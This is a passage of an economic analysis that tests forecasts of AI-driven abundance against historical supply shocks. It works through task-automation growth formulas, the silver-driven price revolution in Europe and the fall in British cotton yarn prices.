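# How fast historical supply shocks spread through economies, and what they imply for abundance from AI

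## The claim of sudden abundance and how to test it

A supply shock is a sudden change in how much of something an economy can produce at a given cost. News reports mostly use the term for harmful shocks, such as a failed harvest or an oil embargo, but this report covers favourable ones, in which a new mine, machine or chemical process makes an input cheaper or more plentiful. Propagation is the spread of a shock's effects from the first cheap unit to users, other prices, total output and incomes, which can take years or generations.

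Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest input to become cheap quickly. Some forecasters expect its falling price to make most goods cheap and transform economies within years. Earlier supply shocks help test that expectation, because prices, output and wages recorded at the time show whether and when the effects arrived.

### The forecasts

The best-known slogan for the idea is the title of a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. *Moore's Law for Everything* takes the long-running pattern of computer chips doubling in power and applies it to the whole economy. Altman expected software to do more and more of people's work and power to shift from labour to capital. He warned that most people would be worse off unless policy changed, and proposed taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds.

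In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. He expected the price of many goods to "eventually fall dramatically", because the costs of intelligence and energy currently "constrain a lot of things", but thought luxury goods and land might become much more expensive. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman thought the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter".

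Other forecasts concern total output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). According to OODA Loop's brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. The brief also quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase could equally mean a doubling every two or three years.

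Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for a number of this size in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He argued that labour limits growth now. A country can build more factories, but it has a fixed labour force to staff them, so each additional factory adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could build and run more factories, and this limit would disappear. Thirty percent is also the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined the term as growth of world output above that rate.

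Most economists expect far less. Several of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, over the next decade. Aschenbrenner's figure is several hundred times larger, and differing guesses about next year's models can't explain a gap that wide.

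### Cheap AI, cheap goods, richer people

Forecasts of abundance tend to conflate three claims: that AI gets cheap, that goods get cheap, and that people get richer. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. Altman's figure of a tenfold annual fall applies only to the price of AI. *Three Observations* gives no date or rate for the fall in goods prices, only the word "eventually".

Cheaper goods may also do little for a particular household. If a family spends 35 percent of its budget on rent, and rents rise by half while everything else becomes 30 percent cheaper, the same purchases cost 98 percent of what they did before. If all prices fall by 30 percent but the family's wages fall by 40 percent, it can buy about 14 percent less than it used to. These numbers are invented, but Altman himself expects land to become more expensive, and he has written that the balance of power between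 capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

Amodei separates growth from its distribution in the same way. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that growth will come easily once powerful models exist, but "what will not come easily is distribution of benefits". According to Chiang's notes in *Read With Me*, Amodei warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos of an unprecedented combination of high GDP growth and high unemployment.

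To keep these claims apart, it helps to measure four lags for every supply shock, each counted in years from the original breakthrough:

1. the time to a large fall in the input's price;
2. the time to majority use, meaning that most of those who could use the input do;
3. the time to a visible effect on total output;
4. the time to gains for typical incomes, such as the real wage of an ordinary worker.

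The claim that AI gets cheap concerns only the price lag. Sudden abundance, as most readers would understand it, requires all four lags to be short. Dating the breakthrough takes some judgement, since decades may pass before anyone can make a laboratory invention in quantity. Choosing the laboratory date over the factory date lengthens every lag by the same number of years, but it doesn't change the gaps between the lags, which show where the spread of a shock was delayed.

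### From a cheap input to a cheap product

How much a cheap input can lower other prices depends first on its cost share, the fraction of a product's cost (or of total spending) that goes to it. If an input with cost share *s* falls in price by *x* percent, the product's cost falls by about *s* times *x* percent. Suppose work that AI could do makes up 10 percent of the cost of a house. If the price of that work falls by 90 percent, the house becomes 9 percent cheaper. If the price then falls by another 90 percent, the total saving rises to 9.9 percent. If the work became free, the saving would be 10 percent.

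The share should include indirect uses. AI that lowers the cost of designing cement plants lowers the cost of cement, and so of houses. The rule also assumes that competition forces producers to pass on their savings, and that builders keep using their inputs in the same proportions.

Builders who can use more of the cheap input and less of the expensive ones save more than the rule predicts. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily users replace one input or task with another when relative prices change. When σ is zero, users cannot substitute at all. When it is below one, the inputs are complements. Each is worth more when the others are plentiful, and if one gets cheaper, users spend a smaller share of their budget on it. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and users spend a larger share on the one that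 gets cheaper.

With a constant σ below one, an input price that falls to a fraction *p* of its old level brings the product's cost down to this fraction of the old cost:

(*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + 1 − *s*)^(1/(1−σ))

With a cost share of 30 percent and σ = 0.5, the first tenfold fall in the input's price cuts the product's cost by 37 percent. A second tenfold fall brings the total cut to 47 percent, and even a price of zero would bring it only to 51 percent. Later price falls matter so little because the input's share of cost shrinks from 30 percent to 12 and then to 4. Altman's annual tenfold decline would have most of its direct effect on such a product within two years. After that, the product gets much cheaper only if AI can do more of the work that goes into it.

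### When whole tasks become free

The same reasoning extends from one product to a whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models total output as depending on many tasks, each of which either people or machines can perform. σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, so every task is essential and total output stays finite even if the amount of some tasks is infinite.

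How large is the finite gain? Write *Y* for total output, *Y*ᵢ for the amount of task *i*, *a*ᵢ for that task's weight, and *r* for (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one. Then:

*Y*^*r* = the sum over all tasks of *a*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^*r*

In a competitive economy each task's term in the sum, divided by the total, equals that task's cost share. Now let tasks with a combined share *s* become free and unlimited. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so their terms vanish from the sum and leave (1 − *s*) of the old total. Solving for output shows that it has risen by the factor

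(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the gain when everyone who performs the remaining tasks carries on exactly as before and nobody joins them. But the freed tasks used to occupy a fraction *s* of the economy's workers and machines. If all of these move into the remaining tasks, each remaining task has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many resources, and output rises by that factor once more. The total gain becomes

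(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1−σ))

Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. In a May 2026 talk of the same title, Jones asked what would happen if software, about 2 percent of US GDP, became infinite, and answered that Americans would be about 2 percent richer. The table applies both formulas to that case and to one in which the free tasks make up 30 percent of costs.

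| Share of costs that becomes free | σ | Rise in output if other inputs stay put | Rise in output if freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.2 | 0.5 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.8 | 8.4 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.2 | 9 percent | 56 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.5 | 43 percent | 104 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.8 | 316 percent | 495 percent |

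Jones's 2 percent matches the row with σ = 0.5 and no movement of resources. So does a rule of thumb in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, which holds that automating an industry with a share *x* of GDP can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − *x*). The post applies this rule to cognitive labour, which it puts at 30 percent or more of GDP, and gets a gain of about 42 percent. That limit holds only at σ = 0.5 with no movement of resources. At σ = 0.8 the same automation would multiply output by four to six, and as σ approaches one the gain grows without limit.

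Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that AI will take over. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones, reports that he uses 0.2. That value fits another of his illustrations, reported by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026): if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. The formula without movement gives exactly this figure at σ = 0.2. If the displaced workers and their equipment move into the remaining tasks, the gain becomes 138 percent. At a low σ, the gain therefore depends heavily on whether former accountants and programmers can do the remaining nursing, building and repair work, and on how many years they need to learn it.

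Bayesian Investor nevertheless expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result, and traces the disagreement to how general-purpose AI will be. In the formulas, they disagree about *s*. At σ = 0.5, output rises tenfold when free tasks make up 90 percent of costs and a hundredfold when they make up 99 percent, even if no workers move to other tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes the divide to how seriously each camp takes the tasks that remain.

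### Levels and growth rates

The formulas give a one-time change in the level of output, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner forecast growth rates. Converting the change into a growth rate requires knowing how long it takes. A gain of 43 percent spread over ten years adds about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth during that period, while the same gain spread over thirty years adds about 1.2. In both cases growth then returns to its earlier rate, unless something else has changed.

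Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, so one that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 | US income per person over the past 150 years |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 1.6 | World economy in the industrial era |
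| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 | Amodei, lower figure |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 4.0 | Amodei, upper figure |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Aschenbrenner; threshold for explosive growth |

The 15-year doubling time comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates Aschenbrenner uses to argue that growth has shifted to a faster rate before. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming and every 58 years in the age of science and commerce that began around 1730. These figures describe total output, which also rises with population, so the 4.7 percent in the table is not directly comparable with the 2 percent for income per person.

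If free tasks were the only source of growth, they would have to cover a large share of all costs to meet the forecasts. Ten years of 10 percent annual growth would multiply output by 2.6. At σ = 0.5, this would require free tasks to cover 61 percent of costs, or 38 percent if the freed resources moved to other tasks at once. Ten years at 30 percent would require 93 percent, or 73 percent with movement. But AI may also speed up invention and the building of new capital, and models that include such feedback can give much higher growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

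### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task or input that stays scarce and limits total output however cheap the others become. In the formulas, bottlenecks make up the remaining 1 − *s*. They differ in what could remove them, and Aschenbrenner's caveats include examples of each kind.

The physical limits come from equipment, materials and time. Aschenbrenner grants that robots might cause a delay of a few years, because engineers must test them in the real world and factories must build the first batches before they can take over production. Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

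Institutional bottlenecks come from rules, organisations and habits. Aschenbrenner writes that regulation might require lawyers and doctors to be human even where AI did the job better, and that fitting today's models into a company's routines takes a lot of tedious work. He expects this work to shrink as AI becomes a drop-in substitute, a cheap new input that users can adopt without changing their equipment, methods or organisation. A firm could then take on an AI system much as it takes on a new employee.

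Distributional bottlenecks depend on who gains, who loses and who can block the change. Aschenbrenner expects society to obstruct the rapid growth of robot factories. Even if nobody blocks the change, who profits depends on who owns the weak links. Jones pointed out in his talk that these are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. Cheap AI raises wages if workers hold the scarce skills, but if land is scarce, the gain goes to landowners and typical incomes may lag far behind total output.

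Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that most of these obstacles are human-made and will be removed under pressure, especially where countries compete in military production. A government at war can suspend a licensing rule within days, but a power station still takes years to build. The larger the share of delay in past shocks that came from physical limits, the weaker his forecast is.

### Which episodes can test the claim

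A useful test case needs a price series that starts before or soon after the breakthrough, and enough evidence on use, output and wages to date at least some of the other lags. American silver after 1500, machine-spun cotton, American and Russian grain, synthetic dyes, aluminium, penicillin, electric motors, computers and solar panels all meet that standard to some degree. These supply shocks spread at very different speeds, so we can ask what the fast ones had in common.

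These historical episodes can't tell us how often cheap inputs transform economies within a given time. The inputs are well documented because they succeeded. Inventions that never became cheap, or became cheap but found few users, left fewer records and are missing from the list, so the sample makes propagation look more certain than it was. It may also distort speed, since cases are often famous for being unusually fast or disruptive. If six of eight episodes took more than thirty years to show up in total output, that would not mean AI has a 75 percent chance of doing the same. The episodes can still show that a particular delay happened, what caused it, and whether a similar cause applies to AI.

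## American silver and the European price revolution, 1500–1650

Between about 1515 and 1650, prices in western Europe rose several-fold in what historians call the price revolution. No other European inflation has lasted as long. During the same period, large amounts of silver arrived from Spain's American colonies. According to *American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022), Europe held about 830 tonnes of silver in 1492 and imported about 7,500 tonnes during the sixteenth century.

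Silver, unlike cotton or electricity, served mainly as money. Its price was the quantity of goods a coin could buy, so when silver got cheaper, everything else got more expensive.

### From the mines to Seville

Spanish colonists began mining at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, in 1545 and at Zacatecas in Mexico a year later. Silver imports into Seville, the port for Spain's American trade, averaged only about 18,700 kg a year in 1546–50. Munro, in *Hamilton and the Price Revolution*, explains that production boomed only after refiners adopted mercury amalgamation. They mixed crushed ore with mercury, which binds to silver, then heated the mixture to drive off the mercury. The process reached Zacatecas by about 1554–57 and Potosí in 1572. Imports averaged 83,400 kg a year in 1561–65 and peaked at about 273,700 kg a year in 1591–95, about fifteen times the 1546–50 average.

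The import figures come from the American economic historian Earl Hamilton, whose 1934 book on the subject Munro reviews. Hamilton and his wife spent 30,750 hours collecting and processing data from Spanish manuscripts. Later research on the two mines supports his figures. The mines produced about 17,060 tonnes between 1551 and 1660, and Hamilton's imports total about 16,890.

### How fast prices rose

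Prices rose less in Spain, where the silver landed, than in southern England or in Brabant, a province of the Low Countries that included Antwerp. Munro compares averages for 1511–15 and 1646–50 and finds that the rise in both places was about twice that in Spain. Hamilton had believed that prices rose most in Spain, but he wrote before better price indices for other countries were available.

The main reason is debasement, which means putting less silver into a coin of the same face value. Spain kept the silver content of its silver coins unchanged from 1497 to 1686. In England, Henry VIII and his successor's government cut the silver in a penny by 83 percent between 1526 and 1553, and Elizabeth I restored most of it in 1560. The table combines Munro's figures for prices and coins to show how much prices rose, measured in grams of silver.

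| Region | Rise in prices | Per year | Silver removed from coins | Rise in silver terms | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 3.5-fold | 0.9 percent | none | 3.5-fold | 0.9 percent |
| Southern England | 6.8-fold | 1.4 percent | 35.5 percent | 4.4-fold | 1.1 percent |
| Brabant | 7.4-fold | 1.5 percent | 48.5 percent | 3.8-fold | 1.0 percent |

After this adjustment, the three regions look much alike. The remaining differences may come from how the indices weight food, since food prices rose faster than those of manufactured goods. Food makes up 80 percent of the English index and 74 percent of the Brabant one, whereas Hamilton gave every good the same weight.

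None of these rates is high by modern standards, since many central banks aim for inflation of 2 percent. The rise in Spain was also uneven. Prices measured in silver rose about 3.2-fold by 1596–1600, or 1.4 percent a year, and then only 7 percent in total over the next fifty years.

### Money, velocity and output

Economists usually analyse the episode with the equation of exchange:

*MV* = *PY*

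In the equation of exchange, *MV* = *PY*, *M* is the stock of money and *V* is its velocity, the number of times a year the average coin pays for newly produced goods and services. *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. Both sides measure the same total spending, so the equation is true by definition and can't show what caused what. The quantity theory of money adds the claim that more money raises prices, because velocity and output depend mainly on other things.

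Nobody at the time counted the coins in circulation, so Chen, Palma and Ward (2021), in *Reconstruction of the Spanish Money Supply, 1492-1810*, estimated Spain's money stock for each year. They started with 396 tonnes in 1492, the midpoint between two estimates of 228 and 565 tonnes, counting gold at its value in silver. They added a share of the metal that other sources supplied to Europe, and the output of the American mines minus what stayed in the colonies, crossed the Pacific or sank. They subtracted outflows to other countries, small losses in minting, and coin wear of 0.24 percent a year. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs to gauge the uncertainty.

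Chen and colleagues estimate that between 1492 and 1650 Spain's money stock grew 7.1-fold and its real output 1.4-fold, while velocity fell by 24 percent. Prices rose 3.9-fold, as the equation implies. They attribute 76 percent of the change to money, measured as its share of all the movement in *M*, *V* and *Y* on a logarithmic scale, regardless of direction. Falling velocity and rising output both held prices down, so the growth of money alone would have raised prices sevenfold.

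The outflow of metal from Spain is the least certain input. Chen and colleagues found no data on it from before the late sixteenth century, so for the years up to 1588 they assume that 91 percent of the American metal left Spain, the same share as in later normal periods. If the true share was 86 percent, the amount that stayed was more than 50 percent larger than they assume. Errors in the money stock also carry over into velocity, which they calculate from the other three quantities.

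The link between money and prices is weaker over shorter periods. From the late 1590s to the late 1640s, the estimated money stock grew by about 75 percent, yet prices measured in silver hardly changed. One possible reason is that Spain issued large amounts of copper coin in those decades. Hamilton thought copper drove silver out of circulation. If it did, the estimate for silver is too high.

### The dispute over causes

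The argument over what caused the price rise began while prices were still rising. In 1556 Martín de Azpilcueta, a cleric of the Salamanca School, wrote that goods and labour had cost far less in Spain before the discovery of the Indies. In 1566 a French royal councillor, Jean de Malestroit, blamed debasement for the rise in French prices, and two years later the philosopher Jean Bodin replied that the main cause was American silver. Hamilton agreed with Bodin, writing that the close match between imports and prices, particularly from 1535 on, showed "beyond question" that American mines were the principal cause of the price rise in Spain.

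But prices started to rise before much American silver arrived. Spanish prices were climbing by 1516–20, and even in the 1520s almost no American silver reached Seville. Between 1496–1500 and 1521–25, prices rose by 51 percent in England and 56 percent in Brabant.

Many historians therefore turned to population growth to explain the inflation. More people need more grain, so farmers plough poorer and more distant land, and grain becomes more expensive to produce. Munro rejects this explanation for the early rise in prices. England had about 2.3 million people in the early 1520s, around half of even the lowest estimate for 1300, so land was not yet scarce. Moreover, population growth can make grain more expensive relative to cloth without raising the price of both. If the money supply and its velocity stay the same and a larger population produces more, the equation of exchange implies that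 the general price level falls.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed a version that avoids this problem. He argued that velocity, the rate at which coins change hands, rose as towns grew and people specialised. The estimates for Spain show velocity falling, but the evidence for England is less settled. The historian Nicholas Mayhew found that velocity fell in every English monetary expansion between 1300 and 1700 except this one.

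Munro attributes the early rise to an older supply shock. From the 1460s, new pumps drained flooded mines in central Europe, and a smelting process that used lead separated silver from copper ore. Output grew from about 13,000 kg a year in 1471–75 to 55,700 kg in 1536–40, and Seville's imports did not exceed that level until 1561–65. Ottoman conquests disrupted Venice's trade with the eastern Mediterranean, and Munro thinks much of the silver went to Antwerp instead. Courts in the Low Countries also began to protect people who bought a merchant's bill from its original holder, which let bills circulate almost like money. Chen and colleagues estimate that Spain's money stock had already grown about two and a half times by 1545.

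Munro concludes that the causes of the price revolution were mainly but not purely monetary, and that the case for American silver as the leading cause is clearest for 1550–1600. He adds that Hamilton had claimed little more than this, and admits that he misread Hamilton for years.

### From Seville to London and Manila

Silver moved quickly once it was refined. The voyage to Spain took about three months from Panama and four from Veracruz or Lima. Spanish law required owners to bring the metal to a royal trading house in Seville and to prove within six months that it had been minted.

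Most of the American silver that reached Spain soon left. The Crown paid soldiers and suppliers abroad and repaid German and Genoese bankers, while merchants bought foreign goods. During the 1590s, at the height of the Dutch revolt, more money flowed out of Spain than arrived from America. By 1561–62, 16 years after mining began at Potosí, Spanish silver made up 75 percent of the bullion that London's Tower Mint coined, and in 1584–85 it made up 86 percent. English mints coined 17 times as much silver a year in the early 1590s as in the early 1510s.

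Much of the rest went to Asia. Europeans paid for roughly two-thirds of their purchases there in bullion, and other silver crossed the Pacific directly from Acapulco to Manila. Estimates of the share of American precious metal that ended up in Asia centre on half.

American silver could be used with almost no adaptation, because mints and merchants on both continents already used silver. Bankers even extended credit on news of an approaching fleet. The long delays were at the mines. Miners worked Potosí for 27 years before they adopted the mercury process, and imports took another two decades to peak.

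### Silver lost at sea

Brzezinski, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The vagaries of the sea*, used losses of silver at sea to study how fast a change in the money supply affected output. Between 1531 and 1810, storms, navigational errors, privateers and naval battles destroyed or diverted silver bound for Spain in 33 years. The average loss was 4.1 percent of the Spanish money stock. Events such as a hurricane near Havana are unrelated to the state of the Spanish economy, so the economic changes that followed these losses are good evidence of their effects.

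After a loss of 1 percent of the money stock, real output fell to about 1 percent below its trend within a year and took four years to recover. Interest rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. Consumer prices took three years to fall by 1 percent, and even then the decline was not statistically significant. People had less money while prices had barely changed, so they bought less.

Credit made the damage worse. Merchants borrowed to buy wool and thread for the weavers who worked for them. In seventeenth-century Toledo, one merchant commonly supplied 100 to 200 producers. When lenders held back, weavers ran out of materials. Cloth production in Segovia fell by 2 percent. Even a late fleet could make borrowing expensive. In a letter of 1553, a Seville merchant complained that during one delay the only credit available cost 60 percent a year.

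Brzezinski and colleagues tested whether the loss of ships, cargoes and crews, rather than silver, could have caused the downturn. They checked disasters on outward voyages, which carried no silver, and found no effect on the economy. A more serious weakness is the output series, which historians estimated from wages, rents and prices. When wages drop at once and prices don't, such a series may show a fall in output even if people produce as much as before. The Segovia figures record actual production and also show a fall, but they cover only one industry.

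The shipwrecks show that a monetary shock could reach workshops within a year. Losing silver made Spain poorer for only about four years, and the results don't suggest that extra silver would have made it permanently richer.

### Spain's boom and decline

The windfall may have left Spain poorer over a century or more. Charotti and colleagues compared Spain with a "synthetic" Spain, a weighted average of England, France, Italy and Sweden that tracked the Spanish economy closely between 1400 and 1500. By 1600, Spanish output per person was close to 40 percent higher than in synthetic Spain, although the lead averaged only 12 percent over 1550–1600. By 1750, Spanish output per person was 40 percent lower.

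They attribute the reversal to a resource curse, in which a windfall harms the rest of the economy. Silver raised Spanish prices, so foreigners bought fewer Spanish goods and Spaniards bought more foreign ones. In about fifty years, annual wool exports through the port of Santander fell from 17,000 sacks to 605. Silver revenue also reduced the Crown's need to bargain with parliament over taxes, and by the mid-seventeenth century parliaments met only for occasional ceremonies.

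The economist Rodolfo Campos (2023), in *Discussion*, questioned whether the method isolates the effect of silver. New crops and colonies also arrived after 1492, so the calculation could equally be measuring the effect of the potato. Silver came in gradually, so the comparison has no obvious starting year. The other countries in the comparison also received silver, in different amounts, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets.

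England has a 73 percent weight in the comparison for output per person, and it was pulling ahead of most of Europe by 1750. Part of the 40 percent gap may therefore reflect England's success. When Charotti and colleagues left England out, their result for total output no longer held, though the result for output per person kept its general shape.

The price evidence is also inconsistent. Charotti and colleagues find that prices in Spain, measured in silver, rose up to 200 percent above those in the comparison, but in the table above English prices rose more than Spanish ones even in silver terms. Their explanation for the loss of exports depends on Spain having become the more expensive country. The food-heavy English index may account for some of the discrepancy, since food prices are a poor guide to the cost of exported cloth.

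Portugal is a parallel case. In *The Cross of Gold*, Kedrosky and Palma (2025) estimate that by 1800 Brazilian gold had left Portuguese output per person 40 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This is only partly independent support, because they use the same method and Palma worked on both studies. In *The Fruits of El Dorado*, a global study, Abad and Palma conclude that within Europe, England and the Netherlands gained most from American precious metals.

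### Who gained and who lost

New money raises the incomes of those who receive it first, before most prices have risen. The first to receive American silver were mine owners, Seville's merchants, the Crown, and the bankers and army suppliers the Crown paid. The colonial government drafted Andean villagers to work at Potosí, and they bore much of the burden.

Inflation also shifted wealth from lenders to borrowers. The largest borrower was the Spanish Crown, which sold annuities that paid a fixed sum each year. Its outstanding annuities grew from 3.6 million ducats in 1516 to 80 million in 1598, and foreigners held most of them. By the late 1590s, the income from a perpetual annuity sold in the 1510s bought less than a third as much in Spain as it had at first.

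Wage earners lost if their pay rose even slightly more slowly than prices. If prices rise by 1.4 percent a year and wages by 1 percent, a worker's wage buys a third less after a century. The economic historian Peter Lindert, whose work Munro summarises, argued that food prices rose faster than wages in this period and severely strained household budgets.

Population growth explains the long decline in what wages could buy better than silver does, because more workers competed for jobs while food became harder to produce. The silver explanation assumes that employers adjusted wages slowly, but the shipwreck study suggests they adjusted them quickly. After a loss of silver, Spanish wages fell faster than consumer prices, and the pay of unskilled farm workers dropped by 4 percent within the year, though skilled shepherds and master craftsmen had more protection. Wages may have been slower to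 rise than to fall, but a labour market that could respond within a year is unlikely to have needed a century to catch up with inflation of about 1 percent a year.

Silver eased shortages of coin and paid for a large expansion of trade with Asia. But if every household has twice as many coins and all prices double, nobody can buy more than before. The price revolution is therefore evidence about how fast a cheap input can spread and who gains from it, but not about whether a cheap input makes goods more plentiful.

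## Machine-spun cotton in Britain, 1770–1850

Unlike silver coins, cotton cloth is useful in itself, so cheaper cloth could make people better off directly. Workers clean and comb raw cotton, spin it into yarn and weave the yarn into cloth. In 1760 British women still spun cotton by hand, on a wheel with a single spindle. By 1780 three English inventors had built machines that turned many spindles at once, and the price of yarn then fell steeply. Machine spinning is the best-known supply shock of the Industrial Revolution, the period from about 1760 to 1840 when British manufacturing began to move from cottages to factories.

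### The labour in a pound of yarn

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, repeated the motions of the hand wheel on a row of spindles. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out, twisted and wound the cotton in one continuous motion. It made tight yarn for the warp, the threads that run the length of the cloth. Samuel Crompton's mule of about 1779 could spin both warp and weft, the crosswise threads, and make much finer yarn.

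Spinners measure the fineness of yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound. A pound of 16-count yarn (16s), which was typical before the machines, contains more than seven miles of thread. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) estimated how many hanks each worker, including the children who helped, spun in a day. Dividing the count by this number gives the days of work in a pound of yarn.

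| Machine | Count | Hanks per worker per day | Working days per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 26 | 0.63 |
| Water frame, 1770s | 24 | 51 | 0.47 |
| Mule, 1770s | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 16 | 74 | 0.22 |
| Mule, 1790s | 40 | 141 | 0.28 |
| Throstle (improved water frame), early 1830s | 24 | 761 | 0.03 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 40 | 828 | 0.05 |

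The original spinning machines multiplied output per worker by three to six. A jenny with 16 spindles did only about three times the work of a spinning wheel, because each spindle made far less yarn than a skilled hand spinner could and threads kept breaking. By the early 1830s, later improvements had multiplied output per worker by another 15 to 20, as mechanics built larger and faster machines that needed fewer people to run them.

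Older accounts describe a more sudden change. The historian Harold Catling estimated that a pound of very fine 80-count yarn took 42 working days to spin by hand and less than two on the first mule. But nobody in Britain spun yarn that fine before the mule, so Catling had to use the speed of Indian hand spinners. The hand-spinning rate is uncertain even for coarse yarn. The economic historian Robert Allen puts it at a pound a day, twice the rate in the table, which would halve all the gains over the wheel.

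The table also leaves out the people who prepared the cotton for spinning. Maw and colleagues include them and estimate that a full-time worker produced about 94 pounds of yarn a year by hand, 187 with an early jenny, 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850.

### Yarn prices

The economic historian Knick Harley collected yarn prices from the account books of cotton firms. The table gives the prices from Harley's paper *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution*, adjusted for changes in the cost of living and expressed in pence per pound at the price level of the early 1820s.

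| Period | Coarse (18s weft) | Medium (40s) | Fine (100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–84 | 47 | 168 | no data |
| 1785–89 | 47 | 142 | 761 |
| 1790–94 | 36 | 97 | 318 |
| 1795–99 | 36 | 77 | 112 |
| 1800–04 | 27 | 55 | 80 |
| 1805–09 | 19 | 39 | 66 |
| 1810–14 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 1820–24 | 11 | 22 | 51 |
| 1825–27 | 10 | 20 | 52 |

The price of fine yarn fell 85 percent in about ten years, but the price of coarse yarn did not halve until after 1800. Before adjustment for inflation, coarse yarn cost 33 pence a pound in both 1769 and the late 1780s, two decades after the first machines. Coarse yarn needs less spinning per pound, so raw cotton makes up more of its cost, and mechanized spinning could reduce only a smaller share of it.

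Arkwright's patent also kept prices up. He and his partners made large profits for more than a decade, until competitors began to copy the water frame and the patent lapsed in the early 1780s. Capacity then grew quickly. Arkwright put the number of machine spindles in England at about 350,000 in 1784, and the Glasgow merchant Patrick Colquhoun counted 1.9 million in Britain in 1787. Both men were partly guessing, and some of the increase may be due to an undercount in 1784. By 1811 there were at least 4.7 million spindles, and by 1845 about 17.5 million.

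### Scarcity moves to weaving and raw cotton

Harley also split the price of a standard piece of printing calico, a plain cotton cloth, into the cost of raw cotton, the cost of spinning and a margin for weaving. The figures below are in shillings, adjusted for inflation, with each part's share of the price in brackets.

| Period | Price of cloth | Raw cotton | Spinning | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
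| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 11.4 (23%) | 31.5 (64%) | 6.1 (12%) |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 11.8 (38%) | 8.2 (27%) | 10.9 (35%) |
| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 6.7 (34%) | 2.7 (14%) | 10.1 (52%) |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 2.8 (29%) | 2.5 (26%) | 4.5 (46%) |

Between the early 1780s and the late 1790s, the cost of spinning fell by 74 percent and the cloth became 37 percent cheaper. Because spinning had made up 64 percent of the cloth's cost, its price would have fallen by 48 percent if weaving, which was not yet mechanised, had not become nearly 80 percent more expensive. Of the 23 shillings saved on spinning, almost 5 went to the people who wove the cloth and organised the weaving. By 1811–15, eliminating the remaining cost of spinning would have cut the price by only another 14 percent.

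Raw cotton became a larger part of the cost too. Its price hardly changed before 1800, while the mills needed more of it every year, so its supply became the next bottleneck after spinning. Enslaved people grew most of this cotton, at first in the Caribbean and Brazil and later mainly in the American South. Southern planters relieved the bottleneck after 1800 by taking over new land, using the cotton gin to strip out the seeds, and forcing many more people to work in the fields, which made raw cotton cheap. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 3.2 million in 1850, when Britain imported some 600 million pounds of cotton.

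### The end of hand spinning

Spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Women could fit it around other work, and it brought in money when farms weren't hiring. Muldrew's *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’* (2011) estimated that over a million women and children in England spun by the mid-eighteenth century, mostly wool, and that their earnings could exceed 30 percent of a poorer household's income. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* gives a lower estimate of about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, for Britain around 1770.

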